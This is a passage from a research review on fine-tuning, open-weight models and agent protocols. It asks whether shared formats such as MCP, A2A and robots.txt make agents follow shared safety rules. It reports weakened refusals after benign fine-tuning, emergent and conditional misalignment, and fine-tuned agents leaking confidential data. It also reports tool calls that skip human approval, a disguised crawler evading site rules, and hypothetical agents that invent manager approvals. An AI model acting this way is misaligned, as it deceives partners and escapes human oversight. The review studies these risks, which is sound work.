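Developers also have some reason to settle on common formats here. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the Laguna models use a tool-call format compatible with the GLM models', and Laguna's developers contributed improved parsers to vLLM. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests published by Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, to check whether companies hosting its models get valid tool calls from them. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer tries to match Moonshot's own service, which had made thousands of calls without a formatting error.

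### Do fine-tuned models still call tools correctly?

The usual test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, and checks whether the model calls the right function with the right inputs.

Moderate training for agent work barely affects BFCL scores. *ProCredit* (2026) trained two models by reinforcement learning in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and tested them on BFCL before and after. With the ProCredit method, the smaller model's accuracy on single requests went from 85.7% to 85.9% and the larger one's from 87.2% to 86.7%. Both improved slightly on longer conversations. Training on tool use itself can also improve performance on tests other than the one it was designed for. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) found that its fine-tuned Qwen models chose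 tools more accurately on outside tests too.

Very heavy training on another task can destroy a model's ability to call tools. Goedel-Prover-V2 is the open-weight model Qwen3-32B further trained on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, found that it had almost stopped calling tools, even when told to use them. After they trained it on just 100 examples of searching a library of theorems, its BFCL score recovered almost completely, even though the calls in those examples used a different format from BFCL's.

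| Model | Correct calls when a function fits | Correctly makes no call when none fits |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| After mathematics training | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| After 100 tool-use examples | 83.8% | 21.7% |
| After 18,000 tool-use examples instead | 80.2% | 49.2% |

The last column shows that the model also learned to call a tool whenever one was available, because every new example included a tool call. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found the same fault in other small models. Only one of its training recipes beat the original model's average on BFCL, and the researchers designed that one after studying why the others had failed. Their earlier training data had no requests that matched a tool's topic but not its function. A purchasing agent with this fault might respond to a question about oak by sending a valid order for it.

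Fine-tuning can also make small models too dependent on one format. *STAR* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on JSON tool calls made a 0.6-billion-parameter model's performance collapse on a test that used Python-style calls.

These results fit the weak claim, but they don't show that network effects are responsible. Goedel-Prover's developers wanted proofs, which the model could write without tools. A firm that needed its agent to place orders would notice the loss of tool use on the first day and could repair it with about a hundred good examples. It would do so even if the agent had only one supplier.

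### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Most research on how models behave after fine-tuning measures whether they refuse harmful requests. Refusal is only a rough guide to whether an agent would disclose that it is an AI or wait for a manager's approval, but it shows how well restraints from earlier training survive.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the user meant no harm. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened them, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones.

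The effect depends heavily on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found this with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used five harmless datasets, three with general instructions and answers and the other two with school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Each training run used 1,600 examples. The researchers counted a model's refusals as weakened if its rate of compliance with harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's.

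By this measure, 81 of the 90 models trained on general instructions had weaker refusals, compared with 3 of the 48 trained on mathematics or medicine. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, but versions given light training on general instructions complied with 34% to 59%. Runs that differed only in their random starting point produced compliance rates up to 26 percentage points apart.

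Cao and colleagues tested whether the models refused less because they had forgotten which requests were harmful. For each original model, they fitted a simple classifier that used the model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the numbers from the end of the request, the classifier still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models. Using those from just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weaker refusals. The fine-tuned models apparently still registered that a request was harmful but were less likely to refuse as a result.

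Training on complete agent tasks has had worse results, so the furniture maker's model may not keep its refusals, even though its old purchase orders cover a narrow task, more like the mathematics problems than the general instructions.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of browsing the web or writing programs. They tested each model before and after training on ordinary tasks and on harmful ones, such as sharing files illegally. The table gives the results for the web agents, with the score before training on the left of each arrow.

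| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

Hahm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between capability and safety, but the table combines the effects of greater skill and weaker restraint. Before training, the models could hardly use a website, so they failed at many harmful tasks as well as ordinary ones. Qwen refused more often after training but still completed four times as many harmful tasks, apparently because it had become more skilled. Llama, however, lost most of its refusals, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose refusals fell from 20% to 3% when the researchers trained it to program.

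Training on tool use can also change behavior that has little to do with refusing requests. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about a thousand tool-call sequences and placed it in a test scenario where it could leak confidential information. The original model leaked it in 4.6% of runs. The rate was 7.3% after training on ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset, 11.0% after training on harmless sequences generated by Claude, and 15.5% after training on harmless sequences generated by Gemini.

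Dixit also used sequences that included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's program. These raised the leak rate to about 25%, and removing every harmful action from the data made no real difference. An owner who checked each training example for bad behaviour could still end up with an agent that leaks more. The model's score on a general knowledge test didn't fall, so an ordinary check of its abilities would have missed the change. However, the leaking test used only one scenario and one model, and neither the original nor the altered versions schemed in several other tests.

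### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some of those answers it expressed a willingness to harm people. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

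Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with a much larger set of questions. They point out that the original 20% headline rate came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, while 48 questions chosen in advance gave 6%. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of twelve open-weight models did so in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

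The models learned most of the coding task before their other behaviour deteriorated. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. However, an owner has to test for misalignment to know when to stop, and a test in the wrong setting may miss it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations in the training data. The resulting models looked well behaved in standard tests but misbehaved when their instructions mentioned coding. By analogy, a purchasing agent might behave well in conversation and badly only when it has an order to place.

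An overall score can hide differences too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open-weight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, so a supplier who saw only the overall rate wouldn't know whether to worry about a model lying or leaking information.

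### Keeping the safeguards

Fine-tuning doesn't always remove restraint. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, 54 of the 138 models kept their refusals without any special effort. Some researchers also train for restraint directly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to decide during a task whether to continue or refuse, then tests them on harmful tasks and uses BFCL to check that they remain useful.

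Hahm and colleagues repaired their agents without retraining them. They used a program to find a few words that, when placed at the start of an agent's answer, made it more likely to refuse harmful tasks. Refusals rose by an average of 68% for web agents and 45% for programming agents, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2%. Because this safeguard is part of the scaffold, it can stay in place when the model changes, but the agent's owner can also delete it.

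Many owners will want to keep at least some restraints. The furniture maker would lose money if its agent leaked its price limits or ordered timber that nobody needed. Removing refusals on purpose may also bring little benefit. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) used the same agent software to compare two models with versions advertised as less likely to refuse. The altered versions had no consistent advantage on security tasks.

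Fine-tuning can also have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary Gemma and Qwen models with versions altered to remove refusals, asking each to decide whether a market would rise. The altered Gemma bet on a rise 12 percentage points more often, and the altered Qwen 7 points more often. Gemma became less confident and Qwen became more confident. A firm that wanted a careful buying agent would have reason not to modify the original model.

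These reasons protect the owner more than anyone else. A firm will fix an agent that leaks the firm's secrets, but it may be satisfied with one that gets cheaper timber by inventing approvals. Some customers also don't want the original behaviour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a commercial AI service that commissioned a model with fewer restraints and sells access to several others.

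### What people do with open-weight models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models, using Hugging Face's records of which open-weight models were made from which others. In about 15% of roughly 320,000 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent.

Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on an altered version to pass on the terms too. When a Gemma descendant's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Passing on the terms is a conduct rule, and a model runs just as well under the wrong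 licence.

Child models also came with shorter descriptions, on average about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of the children's descriptions contained wording that indicated a program had written them. A shorter description gives the next person less information for deciding whether to trust a model, though it doesn't make the model less safe.

Licence trends look different when measured by downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with rules on acceptable use were gaining share from those that permit any use. Both findings can be true, because a few popular models account for many downloads, while Laufer and colleagues counted every model equally.

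Some people remove restraints on purpose. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs, a security company, found 3,471 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to refuse less, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. About 89 new ones appeared each month until a tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and about 338 a month after that. These numbers are small compared with the 1.86 million models in the earlier study. But 10a Labs searched mainly for names and descriptions that advertised the change, so its count leaves out models that lost their refusals by accident.

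The repackagers put these models into a few standard file formats that popular programs can open on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications appeared more often as the models became easier to install through Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally. This growth began before the surge in new altered models. People who had deliberately discarded the safety rules still used the common formats because they needed them to reach users. This supports the weak claim, at least for file formats, and counts against the strong one.

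The original developer can do little about any of this. Techniques for making open-weight models resist harmful changes are still immature, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

### Measuring format and conduct together

No published experiment appears to have tested the same modified agents on both how they use a shared protocol and how they treat the other party. Hahm and colleagues came closest, but their agents worked with websites and programs rather than other agents. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* measured both tool calling and harmful behaviour, but its models were trained to be safer.

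A good test would need to record what agents do as well as what they say. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five unaltered models harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The violations they checked for included leaving an approval field empty or filling it with words such as "skip approval". A model could therefore pass every chat test and still place the furniture maker's order without asking the manager.

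The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety can also depend on the measure used. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed models through several rounds of training. The smallest model gave harmful answers less often but complied with harmful requests more often, possibly because many of its answers made little sense.

Suppose researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of five open-weight models, one on ordinary purchase orders, one on general instructions, and one on orders in which the buyer skipped the manager whenever that secured a lower price. They would need to repeat each kind of training several times because Cao and colleagues found large differences between random starting points. All the agents, including the originals, would use the same scaffold and buy timber from the same supplier's agent through A2A.

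The researchers would record how many messages the supplier's software accepted, how many orders included a false claim of manager approval, and how many agents told a human sales clerk that they were AI systems. They would also count completed orders, so that they didn't mistake an agent's inability to buy anything for honesty.

Based on current evidence, the supplier would probably accept nearly every message from all the agents, but the number of false approvals would depend on their training. The test could be repeated with a scaffold that holds each order until a real manager approves it, to measure how much of that dishonesty ordinary code could prevent.

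## Do agents on the same protocol follow the same safety rules?

Agents that share a protocol often follow different safety rules. Two purchasing agents can send identical orders even when only one tells the sales clerk that it is an AI. The evidence comes from developers' public documents, measurements of web traffic and the protocols themselves.

### What the developers of thirty agents document

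*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 items of information on each of 30 prominent agents. Twelve were chat assistants such as ChatGPT Agent, five worked mainly through a web browser, and thirteen were platforms on which companies build agents for office work. The researchers relied on public documents and developers' corrections, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, and didn't test how any agent behaved.

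| What the Index found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP | 20 |
| Supports A2A | 6 |
| Has no documented default of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable name and addresses by which websites can recognise it | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| States that its crawlers respect robots.txt, a website's list of pages that programs should avoid | 6 |
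| Has no clear statement on how it treats websites' access rules | 16 |

The Index covers only 30 agents, so at least 11 must both support MCP and lack a documented default of disclosing that they are AI. The enterprise platforms had the widest MCP support, at 12 of 13 according to the AI Agent Index website, and they generally leave disclosure to the customer. A furniture maker that built its agent on one of these platforms would have to decide whether the agent told sales clerks it was an AI.

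Missing documentation doesn't prove misconduct, because an agent might tell everyone it meets that it is an AI even if its developer never wrote this down. The Index records "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" only when they confirmed that something was absent. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The six agents that present themselves as Chrome are stronger evidence, because the researchers found the practice itself rather than a gap in documentation. One developer, Browser Use, even advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

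Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so any good conduct they had in common could have come from the models instead of the protocol. They were also finished products, mostly from companies with reputations to protect. If sharing a protocol were enough to produce shared conduct, these agents should have shown it before any customer modified them.

### Required, checkable and hidden rules

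An agent can break some safety rules and still get its message through. Required rules are the exception, because a message fails if its sender doesn't follow them. When the sender breaks a checkable rule, the message succeeds but the partner can find out about the breach. The remaining rules are hidden, so no one outside the sender's organization can see whether it followed them.

| Kind of rule | Example | What happens if the furniture maker's agent breaks it |
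|---|---|---|
| Required | Present a valid access token before reserving timber | The supplier's server refuses the request |
| Checkable | Stay out of the parts of the supplier's website that are closed to agents | The page loads, but the visit appears in the supplier's records |
| Hidden | Show every large order to a manager before sending it | The order goes through and the supplier learns nothing |

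An agent is more likely to lose partners by breaking some of these rules than others. Breaking a required rule makes the request fail at once, so an agent has to follow it much as it has to use the right field names. For a checkable rule, the chance of exclusion depends on whether anyone looks at the records and acts on them. For a hidden rule, the chance is close to zero. The strong claim is therefore plausible for required rules and very weak for hidden ones.

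A rule can change from one kind to another without any change to the protocol. If a supplier asks agents to send no more than ten requests an hour and only counts them afterwards, the limit is checkable. It becomes required once the supplier programs its server to reject further requests.

### Access tokens on MCP servers

The best candidate for a required rule in MCP is authentication, in which a server checks who is connecting to it. MCP usually uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An employee of the furniture maker would log in to the timber supplier's site and approve the connection, and the agent would receive a token to attach to its requests.

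The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorization optional. The first version, in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone, since developers used the protocol mainly to connect tools on their own computers. Later versions added detailed rules for OAuth, but a 2026 draft still described authorization as "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". According to IntuitionLabs, authorization remained optional after the July 2026 revision.

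*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers through security search engines. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's internal customer database, where any visitor could see more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

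*Exposed by Design* audited 414 servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so fewer than 91.8% may have been open to everyone. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but fewer than half had no authentication at all. The gap between the two OAuth figures may come from which servers each team could reach and test.

Servers that do use OAuth often use it badly. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 of them and found at least one security flaw in each. The most common flaws, which affected 96.6% of the servers, involved a feature that lets an unfamiliar agent register itself automatically. Servers offer this feature because many different programs need to connect, and approving each by hand would take too long. In this case, trying to be compatible with more programs made a safety rule harder to apply well.

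Even a working token system would not restrict most of what agents do. For example, an agent with a valid token can order timber that no manager has approved.

### Why ignoring robots.txt costs no compatibility

Websites have had a checkable rule for automated visitors since 1994. A site's owner can place a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address that lists the parts of the site particular programs should avoid. The timber supplier could ask GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI, to stay away from its price pages while allowing every other crawler. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that 94% of about 12.9 million sites had such a file.

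A crawler has to fetch robots.txt in a separate request, and it can skip that step. Its request for a price page then has the same form as any other, so an ordinary web server sends the page. A crawler that refused to use HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages, would have nothing to read, while one that doesn't follow robots.txt can read more pages.

The rule also depends on agents identifying themselves truthfully. Each program sends websites a label called a user-agent string, and the entries in robots.txt refer to those labels, so an agent labelled as Chrome doesn't match an entry for GPTBot. The supplier's records will show a visit to the price page, but the supplier may have no reason to suspect that the visitor was an agent.

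Even so, major search engines have followed robots.txt for decades. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, attribute this to sites and search engines having interests close enough for voluntary compliance to work. Site owners want people to find their sites, and search engines can do without the few pages that owners want to keep out. Scrapers that want as much data as possible often ignore the file. The theory of conventions would predict this difference, because scrapers would give up much more by complying than search engines do.

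### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, a company whose AI searches the web to answer questions, of evading websites' rules on a large scale. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the test behind this accusation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to forbid all automated access, and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When the testers asked Perplexity about the sites, it still described their contents in detail.

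Cloudflare attributed this to a second crawler that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac and kept changing its network addresses. Cloudflare estimated that the disguised crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, ChatGPT's page-fetching program, ChatGPT-User, read robots.txt and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no attempt to return under another name.

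CyberScoop reports that a Perplexity spokesperson called the post a "sales pitch" and denied that the crawler belonged to the company. Perplexity later blamed the result partly on confusion with traffic from an outside service it used, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had something to gain from the accusation. Its test is still fairly persuasive evidence that something fetched the hidden pages for Perplexity's answers, but outsiders can't check the traffic data that Cloudflare used to decide who was responsible.

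Perplexity also argued that robots.txt shouldn't govern this kind of visit. "An AI assistant works just like a human assistant," Perplexity (2025) wrote in its reply. It said a user's agent fetches a page only when the user needs it, and that Perplexity doesn't store the content in a large database or train models on it. On this view, the agent is no more a crawler than an employee's web browser is.

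This argument has some merit. Nobody expects the employee to read robots.txt before opening a page, and the file was designed for crawlers. But an agent may open a hundred pages to answer one question, and it doesn't look at the advertisements that pay for many of them, so the site's owner has a reason to treat the two visitors differently. The argument also addresses only part of the accusation. If an agent may ignore robots.txt because it acts for a user, it can do so under its own name, without presenting itself as Chrome, which Perplexity denies having done.

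### How agents treat robots.txt in 2026

OpenAI has since moved towards Perplexity's position. PPC Land reported that OpenAI removed the wording that had committed ChatGPT-User to following robots.txt. OpenAI now writes in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. The program still has the same name and requests pages over the same protocol, so OpenAI could change this rule of conduct without breaking its agent's communication with websites.

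OpenAI and Anthropic both use MCP, but they have different policies on whether an agent should obey a website's request to stay out. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

The same article reports measurements for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. About 15% of the AI page-fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt.

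Across all AI bots, the share of requests that bypassed robots.txt had risen from 3.3% to 13.26% by the second quarter of 2025, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*. Digiday reported that it had reached about 30% by the last quarter of that year. The 15% for Europe in 2026 covers a different group of bots and sites, so it isn't evidence of an improvement.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that individual crawlers became less compliant. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator openly states that the file doesn't apply. The share can therefore grow because sites disallow more pages or because people send out more agents, and both probably contributed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a review of research on how shops treat agents, cites network data showing that user-triggered visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

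That review also cites a finding that crawlers follow stricter instructions less often than lenient ones. A crawler loses little by waiting a few seconds between requests, but it collects nothing if it stays off the site. If crawlers complied to stay compatible, strictness shouldn't matter, because they can ignore any of these instructions equally easily and still connect.

### Proposed successors to robots.txt

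Several groups want to let website owners state their wishes more precisely. One widely used proposal, llms.txt, is a short guide that points language models to a site's most useful pages. It helps an agent read the site but sets no limits on what the agent may do there.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group, AIPREF, on a standard vocabulary for what AI companies may do with a page's content, such as train models on it. The group planned to finish in August 2025, but its near-final drafts failed to win agreement. In slides for a later meeting, the chairs admitted that they hadn't realised how strong the disagreements were. They moved the target to August 2026. That month, a new draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a warning that none of it reflected the group's consensus. A companion draft on attaching these preferences to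 web pages had expired, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

Rival companies agreed on MCP much faster, because they had little at stake in how it named its fields. Publishers and AI companies want different things from a vocabulary about training, because any term that makes it easier for publishers to refuse leaves AI companies with less data. Even a finished standard would only let publishers express a refusal, not enforce it.

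The proposal from Marro and colleagues covers what agents do on a site rather than what happens to its content. The site's owner publishes a file called agent-permissions.json that lists actions, such as clicking a button or submitting a form, and whether agents may take them. A rule can include conditions, such as a limit of ten posts an hour or a person's confirmation before an agent follows a link. The owner can also add guidelines in plain English, such as a requirement that any account an agent creates has a name ending in "bot".

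Marro and colleagues also wrote a software library that lets an agent's scaffold check each click against the file before the browser carries it out. If popular scaffolds included the library, most agents would follow the rules by default, just as most computers slow down on a crowded link. That would protect against carelessness, but an owner who wanted to ignore the rules could delete the check, and the agent could still click every button.

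The designers deliberately left out enforcement so that small websites could use the file without extra equipment. They expect developers to support it mainly because sites would have less reason to block agents that follow it. That incentive depends on the threat of blocking, so a site that never blocked anyone would be relying on developers' goodwill.

Complete obedience would also be risky, because a malicious site could use the plain-English guidelines to give an agent instructions that harm its user, such as entering the firm's bank details to prove its identity. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text. Careful owners will therefore want an agent that judges which of a site's rules to follow, though dishonest owners can also claim that this is what they want.

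### Human approval

A website can ask for human confirmation through a permission file, but it usually can't tell whether a person confirmed a click. Agent protocols don't solve this either. MCP recommends human oversight of tool calls but doesn't require it, so an agent that asks before every purchase and one that never asks can both conform to the specification.

MCP has optional labels that mark a tool as read-only or possibly destructive, which could help an agent decide when to ask for approval. If a label is missing, the agent should treat the tool as possibly destructive. The MCP Blog (2026) reports that most servers ship without labels. On those servers, an agent that followed this advice would treat a harmless stock check like a deletion. Its owner would soon tire of approving stock checks and might turn approvals off altogether.

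Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined the specifications of five protocols and found that none defines when and how a decision must be escalated to a person. The five were MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

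This result depends on categories that Kang and Diponegoro devised themselves. They were interested in groups of agents that make decisions together, so they also looked for membership rules, debate, voting, records of dissent and audit trails. No protocol scored more than 2 out of 12, but a protocol for calling tools wouldn't be expected to have a voting procedure. MCP does let a server ask the user for information mid-task, but they didn't count this because the protocol doesn't tie the request to the risk of the decision.

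The paper also gets some history wrong. It dates Google's donation of A2A to 2026 instead of June 2025, and it treats IBM's protocol as a separate competitor although IBM had merged that work into A2A. These mistakes don't affect the narrower finding about escalation, which is based on the text of the specifications.

Adding an escalation step to A2A would help owners who already want one, because agents from different companies could then pause an order in the same way. A supplier could also require the name of the manager who approved the order, and phone a few of the managers to check. If suppliers don't check, a modified agent could fill in a name without asking the manager.

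For now, each developer decides when its agents must ask the user for approval. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, some command-line agents asked before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only before steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's Comet browser worked without such checks once it had started a task. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails, and the developers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests.

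HubSpot's platform for building office agents required approval by default when a customer set up an agent, but agents that started automatically could work in the background without approval. If the furniture maker built its purchasing agent to start automatically, a low stock reading at three in the morning could trigger an order for 200 oak boards without the manager's approval.

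## Do conventions among AI agents survive when some agents are altered?

Groups of AI agents usually settle on a shared convention when all they need is to match one another. A few agents that refuse to follow the convention can sometimes overturn it, but the group then tends to adopt another one. Rules that require agents to give something up are much less stable. In the experiment closest to this question, altered agents broke such rules more often than unaltered ones.

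### How a shared word emerges

Most of the evidence comes from the naming game, a model of how a group without a leader settles on one name for something. In each round, two randomly chosen agents pick a word without seeing each other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own last few rounds.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025; preprint 2024) reported the first such result with language models. Each group had 24 copies of one model, choosing among ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. It was instructed to maximise its own points and was never told that it belonged to a group.

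Agents rarely matched at first, but they nearly always repeated a word that had just worked and switched after a failure. In a version with only two words, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a successful word 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, after their first round. A word that became more common by chance therefore produced more matches, which kept more agents using it, until everyone did. Three of the four models reached full agreement within 15 rounds of play across the whole group, and groups of 200 took about as long.

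Some letters won far more often than others, so luck wasn't the only influence. This happened even with models that had no preference among the letters when their memories were empty. The bias came from how they reacted to past rounds. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q, and had last heard M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

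These small biases matter more in larger groups. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), in which the favoured word won more often as the group grew. Above a certain size, every group that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. If formats work the same way, the model that most agents run could determine which format wins.

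*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) varied which agents could interact and found that some populations never settled on one word.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Researchers test an established convention by adding committed agents, which use a rival word in every round whatever happens. An agent is similar if its owner hard-codes a private format into it.

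Based on the points alone, overturning a convention should take half the group. If a share p of an agent's partners use the new word, the old word earns 100 − 150p points on average and the new one earns 150p − 50. The two are equal at p = 1/2.

But agents see only a few recent rounds. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used. If 20% of a large group is committed to the new word, about 6% of ordinary agents will by chance have met three or more committed agents in five rounds. They start using the new word too, which makes others more likely to hear it. With this rule, the new word takes over the whole group once the committed share exceeds about 17%. Below that share, use of the new word levels off before it takes over.

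Real models varied far more than this simple rule suggests. Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to change a convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker of two words without any committed agents.

For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of 25% from experiments in which people played a similar game. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) gives typical estimates of 20 to 30% from theory and experiments. Outside the laboratory, estimates range from 0.3% for some changes in language and society to 40% for the share of women in corporate leadership, so the 25% threshold doesn't hold in every human setting.

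Whether a convention survives also depends on how long the agents interact. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds. In many of Shymanski and colleagues' simulations of simple rule-following agents, a committed minority that could move around the network always won eventually.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the thresholds more systematically in *Indirect tipping*. They used four open-weight models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama and DeepSeek families, with one model per population. Agents remembered three rounds and played for the same points as before. The main word set was eight names for emotions, and the study tested each of the 28 possible pairs in both directions.

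The share of committed agents needed to replace an established word depended heavily on which word was established and which was the challenger. In one DeepSeek pair, a committed group of 3% could replace the first word with the second, but the reverse took more than 63%. Another pair was more even, at 21% and 29%. In a third, the population abandoned one word without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could bring it back. Similar differences appeared with colours, shapes and letters. Indirect routes could sometimes lower the share needed.

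These thresholds are predictions for large populations from a mathematical model that tracks the share of agents with each possible memory. The researchers checked the model against simulations. All the words were equally rewarding, and no population mixed different AI models.

A convention may therefore resist one rival but give way easily to another. Flint and colleagues add that changing which models make up a population could create new weaknesses. Fine-tuning might do this too, but they didn't test it.

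For the weak claim about modified agents, a lasting mixture of words is a more serious problem than an overturned word, because a group that switches from one word to another can still communicate. Ashery and colleagues saw such a mixture when the committed group was too small to convert the others but kept using its own word.

Committed agents also ignore the incentive that is supposed to keep modified agents following the convention. A committed agent in a 3% minority starts out losing about 45 points a round on average, while the others gain about 95. Most owners would give up long before holding out benefited them. So the experiments show what happens if some agents hold out, but not whether altered agents would choose to do so.

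A lasting change may also require the committed minority to stay in the group. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), such a minority shifted a group's decisions, but average behaviour moved back towards its old level once the researchers removed or replaced that minority.

### Groups that mix different models

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put large, medium and small models from the same family in one group, with eight agents of each. They filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, a meaningless string such as "fmhja", and let the agents talk until they agreed on one label. In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. With two models and two labels, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time.

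When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the three labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, with no clear winner. The experiment didn't include fine-tuned copies, but a fine-tuned copy is usually the same size as the original, so size gives no reason to expect either to prevail.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models win because they are better at picking up patterns in their input, so they repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently. The models' instructions included no reward for matching or goal of agreement, yet the groups still converged. This weakens the naming game as evidence for network effects, because models may copy what they have recently seen even when they gain nothing by it.

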